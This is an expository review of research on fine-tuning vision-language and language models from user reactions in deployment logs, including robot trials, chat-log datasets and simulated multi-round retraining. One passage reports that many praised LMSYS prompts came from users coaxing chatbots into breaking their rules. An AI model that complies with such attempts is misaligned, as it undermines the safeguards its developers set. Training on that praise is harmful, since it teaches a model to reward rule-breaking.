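| KTO, two verdicts | 31.4% | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% | – | – | – |
| KTO, three verdicts | 31.4% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% | – | – | – |

The best system won 81.9% of its games after six rounds. To check whether the players had simply improved, Chen and colleagues redeployed the starting version in the last round. It won 33.0%, so the players' practice explains almost none of the gain. The players did change how they wrote, using fewer different words by the third round. Since the same 33 people produced the training data and the test games, the retrained model may have adapted to their habits and could win less often with other people.

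Individual turns improved less than whole games. The VLM did exactly what a human judge would have done in 31% of turns at the start and 52% at the end. Two people playing together reached 79% and won all 50 of their games. Much of the VLM's success therefore depended on players correcting it until it got the selection right. A stockroom worker who asks only one question would see the smaller, per-turn improvement.

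Progress slowed after the third round. With about 330 games per round, each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the small dip in rounds 4 and 5 and the rise in round 6 could both be due to chance. The team suspected that the LoRA adapters were too small and reran rounds 4 and 5 with additional adapters in the vision encoder. Success was slightly higher, but the slowdown remained. The team also hypothesized that the original training settings no longer suited the larger dataset.

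### Why approval worked better than rejection

One system, which used KTO with the two-verdict decoder, got worse after the second round and began to produce malformed commands, such as an order to deselect with no shape named. In response, Chen and colleagues gave desired and undesired answers equal weight and restricted the output to valid commands. This stopped the malformed commands, but the system's success rate stayed low.

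They suspect that KTO works poorly when the same model is fine-tuned repeatedly. Both KTO systems continued from their last checkpoint, while the other four started afresh in every round. That can't be the whole explanation, because KTO with the three-verdict decoder also continued from its last checkpoint and kept improving. The two-verdict decoder's mistakes may have contributed, since KTO would have made a good answer less likely whenever the decoder marked it as bad. The three-verdict decoder classed more of those answers as neutral, which KTO ignored.

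Training on approved answers alone worked best with either decoder. After three rounds, it led REINFORCE by 8 points with the two-verdict decoder, more than chance would explain, and by about 4 points with the three-verdict decoder, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues say the likely reason is that a rejection makes one action less likely without indicating which of the many others would have been right. If a worker rejects "12", every other number is still possible, whereas approving "24" identifies the answer to repeat. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the trial doesn't prove that rejected answers are useless.

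Learning only from approved answers has its own limit, because users can't approve an answer the model never gives. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar limit in *CoachSI*, using a robot model in simulated kitchens. The model completed 47.4% of long tasks, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the stove. Further training on its own successes raised that to 51.9%. When a separate VLM with frozen weights named the next step during practice, the robot succeeded at tasks it had failed alone, and training on those successes raised its score to 59.3%. That coach read a text description of the scene, and with a coach that saw only camera images, the robot scored 56.8%. In both cases the robot worked without a coach in the final test.

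Those simulations involved no people, but a user's correction can likewise supply an answer that the model might never have produced by itself. RESPECT used the players' corrections only as judgments of the model's responses and as context for the next turn.

### Robots that learn from what people say

IDEFICS2-8B is an old model. A current VLM would probably start well above 31% in the same game and have less room to improve, though it might also interpret reactions more accurately. Later trials have mostly used robots instead of VLMs that answer in text. Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM extended to produce movements.

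A few months before the picture game, *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used spoken corrections to train a two-armed robot. The robot had two neural networks. One used camera images to choose a short instruction every four seconds, and the other turned the instruction into movement. A person nearby could say "stop" and then give a better instruction, such as to move left. The robot obeyed at once and stored the words with its camera images. The next update trained the first network to give that instruction itself in similar scenes. The update also included the original training data and left the movement network unchanged.

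The robot packed items into a bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate. Fine-tuning on the corrections raised its success at individual stages of these tasks by 15 to 45 points. Each result comes from only 20 attempts, so the margin of error is around 20 points and the smaller gains could be chance. Bag packing improved repeatedly over several rounds of corrections. By the end, the robot did almost as well alone as the earlier version had done with a person correcting it live. The remaining failures came mostly from movements that the frozen network could not perform, whatever instruction it received.

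Robot developers have also found a way to learn from failures. *π0.7* (2026) describes a VLA whose training data include test runs by earlier versions and moments when people took over. Each example has a text note about its speed, its quality and whether it contains a mistake. In use, the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes, so the model can learn from a bad run without imitating it. Leaving out either the test runs or the notes worsened performance on every task in the comparison. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that restocks supermarket shelves and likewise learns with a text marker for how good an action was. Developers could mark rejected answers in a VLM's log the same way, which might make better use of them than REINFORCE or KTO did in the picture game.

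Larger fleets learn mainly from whether a task succeeded. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one VLA across eight tasks, from restocking groceries to making tea. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and people occasionally intervened. The VLA trained on a mixture of old and new runs, and the robots regularly received the latest version. It reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots improved a shared model from task outcomes, without new demonstrations or corrections.

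These robots have a practical advantage over a question-answering VLM. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. A gripper can sense whether it is holding something, so early projects could collect hundreds of thousands of grasp attempts.

Labels can also come from people's ratings. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 250 people rated videos of a robot's gestures in five rounds of 50. GPT-4.1 wrote the gestures, and the researchers fine-tuned it after each round but the last, starting each time from the previous version. This trial covers less of the retraining loop than the picture game did, because GPT-4.1 worked only with text and the raters didn't talk to the robot.

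Other robot systems store corrections outside the weights. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) collected five to eight corrections per task. In each, a person took control of the robot and explained what had gone wrong. A VLM turned these corrections into a rule, such as keeping a mug upright while setting it down. The system then used the rule to choose among the movements proposed by the frozen robot model. Average progress on real-world tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) saves people's corrections in a file of skills, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses people's corrections to edit the list of features that a robot considers.

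### What the two trials mean for an interaction log

The labels in both VLM trials were better than those an ordinary log would provide. The library's catalogue was independent of the VLM and its users, so it could be used to catch answers that only sounded right. In the game, the players always knew the right answer because their screen marked the targets. A stockroom worker who asks how many rolls are in a carton doesn't know the answer, and so is much more likely to approve a wrong one. Ordinary chat logs pose a further difficulty because the conversation follows no fixed task.

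The stockroom would do better to use the library's method for questions about contents and quantities. A supplier's delivery note lists the products and their counts, so the update system could compare the assistant's answers with it and keep only those that match. The system could then use user reactions for questions that no record covers, such as whether a carton looks damaged. Even with a good record, the retained examples would still be biased towards easy cases, so somebody should label a sample of the rejected photographs by hand.

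The small amounts of data needed are encouraging for small deployments. The library got most of its gain from about 1,350 photographs. In the game, a single round of about 330 games, with some 2,400 turns, raised success by 24 points. A batch of 1,000 stockroom events is similar in size. But each shelf photograph shows a whole row of labelled books, and every game used the same kind of command and the same pool of shapes. Stockroom events would cover more varied questions with only one answer each, so the same number of them would probably improve the model less.

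Neither trial tested whether retraining had weakened the VLM's unrelated skills. Chen and colleagues expect that specialising in the game weakened the model's other abilities, and they kept the original model as the decoder because they thought training might have damaged its general knowledge of language. The library team tested reading in other settings, where the VLM improved, but did not test skills such as counting objects or describing a scene. Years earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had built a safeguard against such losses into their captioning model. At each update, they penalised any difference between the new version's word probabilities and the original's on random other images. Such a penalty limits damage only for the kinds of images and outputs that it samples.

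Both trials also moved a VLM into a new setting that stayed largely the same. The library's books and catalogue hardly changed in two weeks, and the game kept the same rules and 912 shapes. Old examples never became wrong, so the teams could safely train on everything they had collected. That would not be safe in a stockroom where the cartons change. Six updates are also too few to reveal damage that builds up slowly, which researchers have studied mainly in simulations. To show that retraining can keep up with a changing environment, a trial would have to change some of the right answers between updates and measure how quickly the retrained model learns the new ones, with a frozen copy answering the same questions for comparison.

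## Studies of real conversation logs as training data

Researchers study ordinary use, where conversations don't come with labeled correct answers, mainly through two public collections of text conversations. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a site where people compare chatbots. Comparable work on logs with images is scarce, so the evidence in this section comes from text-only models.

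### What users leave behind

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that went beyond one answer. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

| Type of feedback | Cases | A stockroom equivalent |
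|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | 37 | "I meant how many rolls are in the carton" |
| Asking for clarification | 24 | "Are you sure?" |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | 18 | "No, these hold 24 now" |
| Pointing out an error only | 13 | "That's wrong" |
| Approval or thanks | 9 | "Great, thanks" |

Users rarely express approval, probably because thanks, unlike corrections, don't help them get a better answer. This limits the data for an update loop that trains only on approved answers, the method that worked best in the picture game.

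Only 334,319 of the million conversations continued after the first answer, so in the other two thirds the user left no reaction. A stockroom worker who leaves after one answer may have got the right count, or may have given up and counted the rolls by hand.

A user who replies is not necessarily satisfied. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes chatbots steered towards messages that had kept people talking. Human raters preferred some of these chatbots to the original, but the chatbots also tended to write more controversial or unfriendly messages. The most controversial version used the simplest signal, whether the user had replied. In a stockroom, a long conversation would more likely mean that the first answer had failed.

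Automatic tools often misclassify these reactions. The language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in 2024 found 58 of the 101 real cases of feedback, but it also marked 76 other passages as feedback by mistake. Many of its errors were debatable. For example, after a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked whether they could build it on their own computer. The model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question.

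In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. RESPECT's decoder was far more reliable, but it only had to interpret reactions to one kind of task.

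### Who gives feedback

The users who react are not a random sample. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that led to praise with 1,000 random ones in each collection, and found the praised prompts slightly more toxic. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised prompts came from people who were trying to make the chatbot break its rules and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, praise tended to follow specific, demanding requests. Fine-tuning that rewards praised answers could therefore make a model more helpful on one site and less safe on another.

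A stockroom would have a different bias, because if two workers out of 20 write most of the corrections, the assistant will mostly learn about the products they handle and the words they use. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 feedback examples from WildChat and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Feedback from more users produced a better reward model. The stockroom could limit how many events one worker contributes to an update, and occasionally ask a random sample of workers who give no feedback whether the assistant's answers were right.

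### What feedback adds

Researchers disagree about whether the content of a complaint helps. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions where users had complained about an older model's answer. For one set of 20,000 answers, it saw only the question. For another set of the same size, it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on each set. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised the score of one of the two, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered its score from 27.97 to 23.38 on a benchmark of longer, harder ones. They suggest that the harder questions were already clear, and that training on complaints may teach a model to look for unstated wishes instead of following the request closely.

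Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that part of the problem lies in the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing a condition or deleting an essential detail. Another model tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback explaining the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. On a smaller sample, telling it only that the answer was wrong raised its success rate to 89.7%.

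A repeat of the test used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the revisions made with feedback against those made without it. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge chose that revision in just 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The revisions made without feedback more often improved style, which seems to have influenced the judge's choices.

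The results from real conversations are less certain than those from planted errors. A language model judge classified each complaint as resolved or unresolved. On real conversations, its labels matched a human's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors. Even on planted errors, the judge selected the only corrected answer in just 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash.

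The judging errors were also related to the model's own weaknesses. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the same error without help, and 72.2% if it needed feedback. An acceptance test that uses a similar model as judge may therefore miss improvements that only users could have supplied. For questions about quantities, the stockroom should test updates on cartons that somebody has counted.

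Feedback that helps with one user can be wrong for others. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its judgments.

### Learning from the next message

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, called SDPO, needs no feedback decoder. It compares how the model would answer before and after seeing the user's next message. The training steps are:

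1. Take the conversation so far, $x$, the logged answer, $y$, and the next user message, $u$.
2. At each position in the answer, compute the model's probabilities for the next token from $x$ alone.
3. Put $u$ into the prompt as a hint and compute the probabilities again.
4. Adjust the weights so that the first set of probabilities moves towards the second.

The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, u, y_{<i})\right)$$

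KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The bar over the second $\theta$ means training treats those probabilities as a fixed target during each step.

Suppose the stockroom assistant gives "12" a probability of 0.7 and "24" a probability of 0.1. When its context includes the worker's next message, which says the cartons now hold 24, those probabilities become 0.05 and 0.9. The log-ratios are $\ln(0.05/0.7) = -2.64$ for "12" and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for "24", so training makes "12" less likely and "24" more likely. If the worker instead asks about paper bags, the probabilities and the weights hardly change. As with ordinary fine-tuning, a mistaken correction can change the weights as much as a true one.

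The researchers started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, leaving 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 usable exchanges. Training on them raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its scores for instruction following, mathematics and coding, creative writing, and general knowledge also rose slightly. Training on 14,000 random conversations instead raised the win rate only to 50.7% and lowered the mathematics and coding score from 14.0 to 13.4.

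Training with SDPO can also undo what a model learned earlier. In a test with simulated users, the preferred writing style switched to its opposite after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adopted the new style. A changed fact about a carton may be harder to learn, since the model already knew how to write in both styles but would not already know the new fact.

### Sorting the log before training

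*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system that involves more data preparation. The model first turns each user's feedback into explicit rules, such as "explain technical terms", and UNO discards conversations that yield none. The model then rewrites its original answer to follow the rules, which gives a pair of answers, one better and one worse. UNO groups these pairs by the similarity of their questions and rules.

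For each group, UNO asks the model to guess the rules from the questions alone. If the guesses are close to the rules from the log, the feedback fits what the model already knows, and UNO trains a LoRA adapter on the group. The adapter learns from

$$L = -\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right) - \frac{1}{2}\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

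where $y^+$ is the rewritten answer, $y^-$ the original one, $P_0$ the model before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant set to 0.1. The first term, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better answer. UNO keeps the adapter only if its answers beat the original model's in at least 53% of comparisons on held-out examples, with the model itself as judge.

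If the guesses are far from the rules, the feedback could be useful new information or a mistake, and UNO can't tell which. In that case, it trains an adapter to act as a critic. The original model writes a draft, the critic predicts what a user would object to, and the original model revises the draft. Groups whose first adapter fails the check also get a critic. A correction about new packaging would probably be handled by a critic, because the old model's knowledge gives it no basis for predicting the change.

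On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's average score over four groups of tasks from 64.3 to 66.9. Training one adapter on all the same pairs lowered the average to 63.0 with DPO and 64.0 with supervised fine-tuning. Separating the groups therefore mattered more than the training loss. Comparing guessed and logged rules did not directly affect the final scores, because the later check also caught the bad adapters, but it avoided more than half of the DPO training on three of the four groups. In use, the full system took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer.

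Wang and colleagues also trained on 1,200 real WildChat conversations, and UNO again did better than the alternatives they tried. They evaluated the results with Peng and colleagues' reward model, which was itself trained on WildChat feedback.

### Limiting what each remark changes

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. A worker might write that the carton holds 24 rolls, that the answer should be shorter, and that they also need printer paper. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that splits such a message into parts and labels each one *fix*, *spec* or *null*. A *fix* is something every correct answer to the question needs, such as the right count. A *spec* is an optional preference, such as a shorter answer. Everything else is *null*, including the request for printer paper.

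SLIFT trains two LoRA adapters. The first, the Generalist, learns only from fixes, using a variant of SDPO:

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_G \,\|\, P_{\text{fix}}\right) + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_G \,\|\, P_0\right)\right]$$

$P_G$ is the Generalist's distribution for token $t$ given only the question. $P_{\text{fix}}$ is the original model's distribution given the question and the fixes, and $P_0$ is its distribution without the fixes. The second term keeps the Generalist close to its old behaviour, much like the penalty in Hawkins and colleagues' captioning model.

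The second adapter, the Specialist, takes the question and the Generalist's answer as input. It outputs either no change or a suggested change, which the Generalist then makes. Its training examples come from the specs, but during use it receives no user feedback, so it has to predict from the question and answer whether a refinement fits.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 feedback examples from WildChat and ran SDPO on the same data for comparison. The table shows their results alongside those of the original SDPO experiment. IFEval measures how often a model follows all the checkable instructions in a prompt, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

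| Experiment and training method | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO experiment: no update | 83.9% | 49.3% | 62.5% |
| SDPO experiment: SDPO, selected logs | 85.0% | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| SDPO experiment: SDPO, random logs | 84.5% | 50.7% | 62.4% |
| SLIFT experiment: no update | 82.6% | 44.5% | 62.3% |
| SLIFT experiment: SDPO | 79.8% | 41.8% | 60.5% |
| SLIFT experiment: SLIFT | 86.4% | 47.7% | 62.2% |

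SDPO improved the model in the first experiment and damaged it in the second. Li and colleagues used different WildChat data, trained a LoRA adapter, and had less reason than SDPO's inventors to tune it well. Still, the conflicting results show that a gain on one sample of logs may not carry over to another. Only SLIFT's developers have tested it so far.

In the real logs, only 19% of the feedback parts were fixes, 43% were specs and 38% were null. When Li and colleagues sent fixes and specs through the same adapter, the IFEval score fell from 86.4% to 82.9%. It fell to 72.2% when they removed the examples that taught the Specialist to leave a good answer alone. The labels were imperfect, since a separate model agreed with only 83% to 85% of them.

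Li and colleagues also compared the usability of feedback from simulated and real users. They used a language model to rate feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. Feedback met this standard in 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks, which use simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks with real users, even though the latter came from a collection already filtered for feedback. Differences in task type explained little of the gap. Results from simulated users, including most of UNO's, therefore probably overstate how much a model can learn from real logs.

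### A filter gets worse when the environment changes

A filter's reliability depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the stockroom's filter accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, the share of wrong answers in the accepted set is

$$\frac{0.05(1-a)}{0.60a + 0.05(1-a)}$$

When 700 of the model's 1,000 answers are right, the filter accepts 420 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 3.4% of the training data is wrong. After several suppliers change their packaging, only 200 answers are right. The same filter then accepts 120 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 25% of the training data is wrong. The filter therefore becomes less reliable when the model most needs an update. It also accepts fewer answers, so collecting 1,000 accepted answers takes about 6,250 exchanges instead of 2,300.

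The calculation assumes that the filter's error rates stay the same. They could easily rise, since the workers may not know the new counts either. If the filter accepted 10% of wrong answers after the change, 40% of the training data would be wrong. Deliberately false feedback would increase that share.

Corrections work in the opposite direction, because a model that makes more mistakes receives more corrections. If workers supply the right answer for a fifth of the mistakes, the log gains 60 corrections before the change and 160 after it. Adding those 160 to the 160 accepted answers would halve the error rate to 12.5%, if the corrections are right. The staff could also check 100 accepted answers by hand before each update. Finding about 25 errors instead of the usual three or four would be a clear warning.

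### Training on another model's conversations

The WildChat logs are a poor source of answers to imitate because the answers came from OpenAI's models, mostly older ones, while the models in training were from other developers. In the SDPO experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37.9% to 18.9%. In the SLIFT experiments, Qwen3-8B beat the logged answers in 77% of comparisons before any training.

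Logs written by a different model cause problems even for methods that learn from users' reactions, because those reactions concern mistakes that the new model might not make. Li and colleagues show that the possible error in each training step grows with how much the logged answers differ from those the model would write. A stockroom that trains its model on its own log has an advantage, since the current model wrote the latest answers. Such data, from the same version that is being trained, is called on-policy. The advantage shrinks as the log ages and the model changes.

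The real-log experiments also trained each model once and then tested it on benchmarks, so no user ever reacted to the updated version. Suppose an update corrects the count of rolls but also makes the assistant add a paragraph about packaging. Workers would soon complain, but a fixed log contains no complaints about a habit the model acquired after the log was collected. Li and colleagues did run a second round of training on new feedback. The average MemoryBench score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 in the first round and to 54.9 in the second, but the users in both rounds were simulated.

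### What pictures would change

SDPO would be the easiest of the three methods to adapt to a VLM, because the photograph would stay in the prompt when the model computes each set of probabilities. UNO would need to compare photographs as well as text when it groups conversations. SLIFT's labelling step takes only the question and one piece of feedback as input. It would also need the photograph to decide whether "24" is a fix, and even the photograph may not show how many rolls are inside a closed carton.

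Photographs could make some feedback easier to check. If a worker says the assistant misread a label, a second model can check the label, whereas much of the feedback in text logs is about taste. But the log has to store the photograph at a high enough resolution to read the small print and record which of several boxes the worker meant.

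## Simulations of many updates in a row

Kongsilp used simulated users to extend the loop far beyond the picture game's six rounds, in 127 text-only runs that lasted from two weeks to a year.

In each run, a small language model with a LoRA adapter attempted tasks during the day and was trained at night. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters in most runs and 1.7 billion in a few. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. Every day the model attempted 30 shopping requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. It searched and clicked through pages until it bought something or reached the 15-step limit. The simulated user then reacted, and a judge decided whether the model should learn from the attempt. Each accepted attempt became a lesson, the equivalent of an event in an interaction log.

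Each night, the adapter was trained further. This training replayed the 150 most recent examples, which covered only about 40 to 50 lessons because each step of a lesson was one example. The next morning, the new adapter was tested on an exam of 50 requests that were never used in training, then deployed regardless of its score. The exam score is the average match between purchase and request, from 0 to 100.

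### Who decides what the model learns

Kongsilp compared several judges. The true outcome, WebShop's own score for each purchase, was an upper bound, because a deployed system rarely has it. The stated verdict was what the simulated user meant, read without error. In other runs, the model judged its own attempts, with or without the user's words. The last judge was a feedback decoder, a separate model with frozen weights that was given the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt.

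| Judge | Simulated user | Score on day 14 | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14.2 | – |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 61 on day 365, in a separate single run |
| Stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 | – |
| Model itself, without the user's words | Plain | 27.0 | – |
| Model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | – |
| The same, in year-long runs | Plain | 15 | 5 on day 365 |
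| First decoder | Plain | 39.7 | – |
| Second decoder | Realistic | 22.5 | – |
| Third decoder | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 on day 60 |

Most of these scores are averages of five runs. When the model was judged by the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed near that level. Self-judging worked almost as well at first, reaching 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, scores had fallen in all nine of these runs. The year-long runs peaked at about 52 around day 6, and three of the five ended at 0. Kongsilp also tried three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning, but scores still fell sharply in the second week.

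The first decoder accepted at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, while the true outcome supplied about 250. Even so, four of the decoder's five runs ended between 34 and 59. So few lessons were enough because the model mainly had to learn to complete the purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it had almost stopped buying.

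### Polite thanks after a failure

The plain simulated user chose from a few fixed sentences that matched the outcome. For the later runs, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote more realistic reactions, including vague replies and polite ways of giving up. The second decoder was trained on about 48,000 reactions labelled by a larger model, but it often classified polite reactions as approval. Three of the five runs with this decoder fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

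Each of the three runs had trained on one to three polite give-ups that night. In the loafers example, the model had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The decoder gave this reaction its top score, so the failed attempt was used for training. A model that learns not to buy gets more polite give-ups, which the decoder can again mistake for approval. Failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of everything these three runs learned from.

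The third decoder first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was positive. On the same recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as approval, compared with 15.8% for the second decoder. However, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second. Kongsilp built it after seeing the earlier failure and put a nearly identical example in the decoder's labelling guide, so it might do less well on other kinds of polite failure.

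Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Even a 1% error rate is risky when the model starts out failing most of its tasks. If the model buys nothing in 24 of its first 30 tasks and the user gives up in half of those, the first day produces 12 give-ups. The third decoder would approve 0.12 of them on average, so roughly one run in eight would learn from a give-up on the first night.

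A count threshold didn't solve the problem of a single bad lesson when Kongsilp repeated the runs with the second decoder. This time, training began only after five new lessons had accumulated, and every lesson had the same weight regardless of its length. Two of the five runs still ended between 0 and 3. With so few runs and two changes at once, it's impossible to tell whether waiting helped.

Waiting to collect a larger batch before each update reduces the role of luck but doesn't make the labels more accurate. Suppose each accepted event has a 30% chance of being wrong. A single-event update is entirely wrong 30% of the time, while a batch of five has a wrong majority 16% of the time. A batch of 1,000 will almost never have a wrong majority, but it will still contain about 300 wrong labels. This calculation assumes independent errors, so larger batches would give less protection in a stockroom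 where one very polite worker supplies much of the feedback.

### Users who cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also ran the loop on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Customers often thanked the model sincerely after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The third decoder interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%.

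Training on the true outcome also lowered the larger model's overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These figures come from only three runs, and changes of less than 10 points could be noise. But the 22-point fall in telephone support suggests that a log of mostly easy cases can narrow a model's abilities even when every label is correct.

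### Correct lessons that were too few

In the third decoder's four initially successful runs, scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although at most 10% of the lessons were failures. With the true outcome as judge, the model still scored 62 on day 60. The decoder accepted so few attempts that the model got about two new lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was the judge.

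The cause of this decline is unknown, but having few examples to learn from doesn't seem enough to explain it. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models on their own programs. When they hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem but kept the training set the same size, the result hardly changed. In another test, adding just eight of a model's own working game projects to its training data raised the share of new projects that ran cleanly from 8.8% to 11.3%.

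Repetition may be more harmful. When Zhou and colleagues instead added 67 exact copies of existing training projects, the share fell to 5.6%. At two lessons a day, Kongsilp's replay of 40 to 50 lessons reaches back more than 20 days, so the model trained on the same lesson on 20 or more nights. When the true outcome was the judge, each lesson stayed in the replay for only about two nights. Limiting the true outcome to two lessons a day, as Kongsilp suggests, would show whether having few lessons causes the decline. Also varying the length of the replay would separate the effect of having few lessons from the effect of repeating them. A stockroom that updates its model every 50 days would train it on the same events much less often.

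### Small models, a scripted user and no acceptance test

These models are much smaller than the VLMs that companies deploy. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that smaller models in particular may mislabel solutions when they check their own work, so a larger model might keep its gains from self-judging for longer. But the 32-billion-parameter model that labelled reactions for the third decoder still mistook half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones for approval. A decoder of any size also can't extract information that the user doesn't have.

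Kongsilp also wrote the rules for WebShop's simulated user, including how often it gave up politely. If real users complain more openly, collapses on the first night should be less common. Other researchers designed the τ²-bench customer, so the results with it are more independent evidence that a user's thanks can be misleading.

Sudden collapse is more likely in the shopping task than in a stockroom, because nearly all of the shopping score depended on one habit and a single lesson could make up most of the first night's training. A stockroom assistant has to know many separate facts, so one wrong count among 1,000 events would mostly affect questions about that carton, and slow decline is the greater concern.

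An acceptance test could have prevented much of the damage. The morning exam could detect the sudden drops to between 0 and 3, but the new adapter went into use anyway. The slow decline in the third decoder's runs averaged about one point a day, too little for a 50-task exam to detect from one morning to the next. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would have revealed it. After a rollback, the staff would need to remove the bad lessons from the store, or the next update would train the model on them again.

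### How wrong labels compound

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a decoder, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3, while none of the other 13 did.

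A slow decline needs a different explanation. Repeated training on the answers a filter accepts should keep improving the model if the filter accepts right answers more often than any kind of wrong answer, but some errors pass more easily than others. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes self-training as a selection process that removes the errors a checker can detect and keeps the rest.

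In the stockroom, suppose 50% of the assistant's answers are right, 40% are obviously wrong, and 10% are outdated counts that the workers still remember. Workers approve 60% of right answers, 5% of obvious errors and 80% of outdated counts. If each new version reproduces the mix of approved answers, the share of answer type $k$ after the next update is

$$p_{t+1}(k) = \frac{a_k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_j a_j\,p_t(j)}$$

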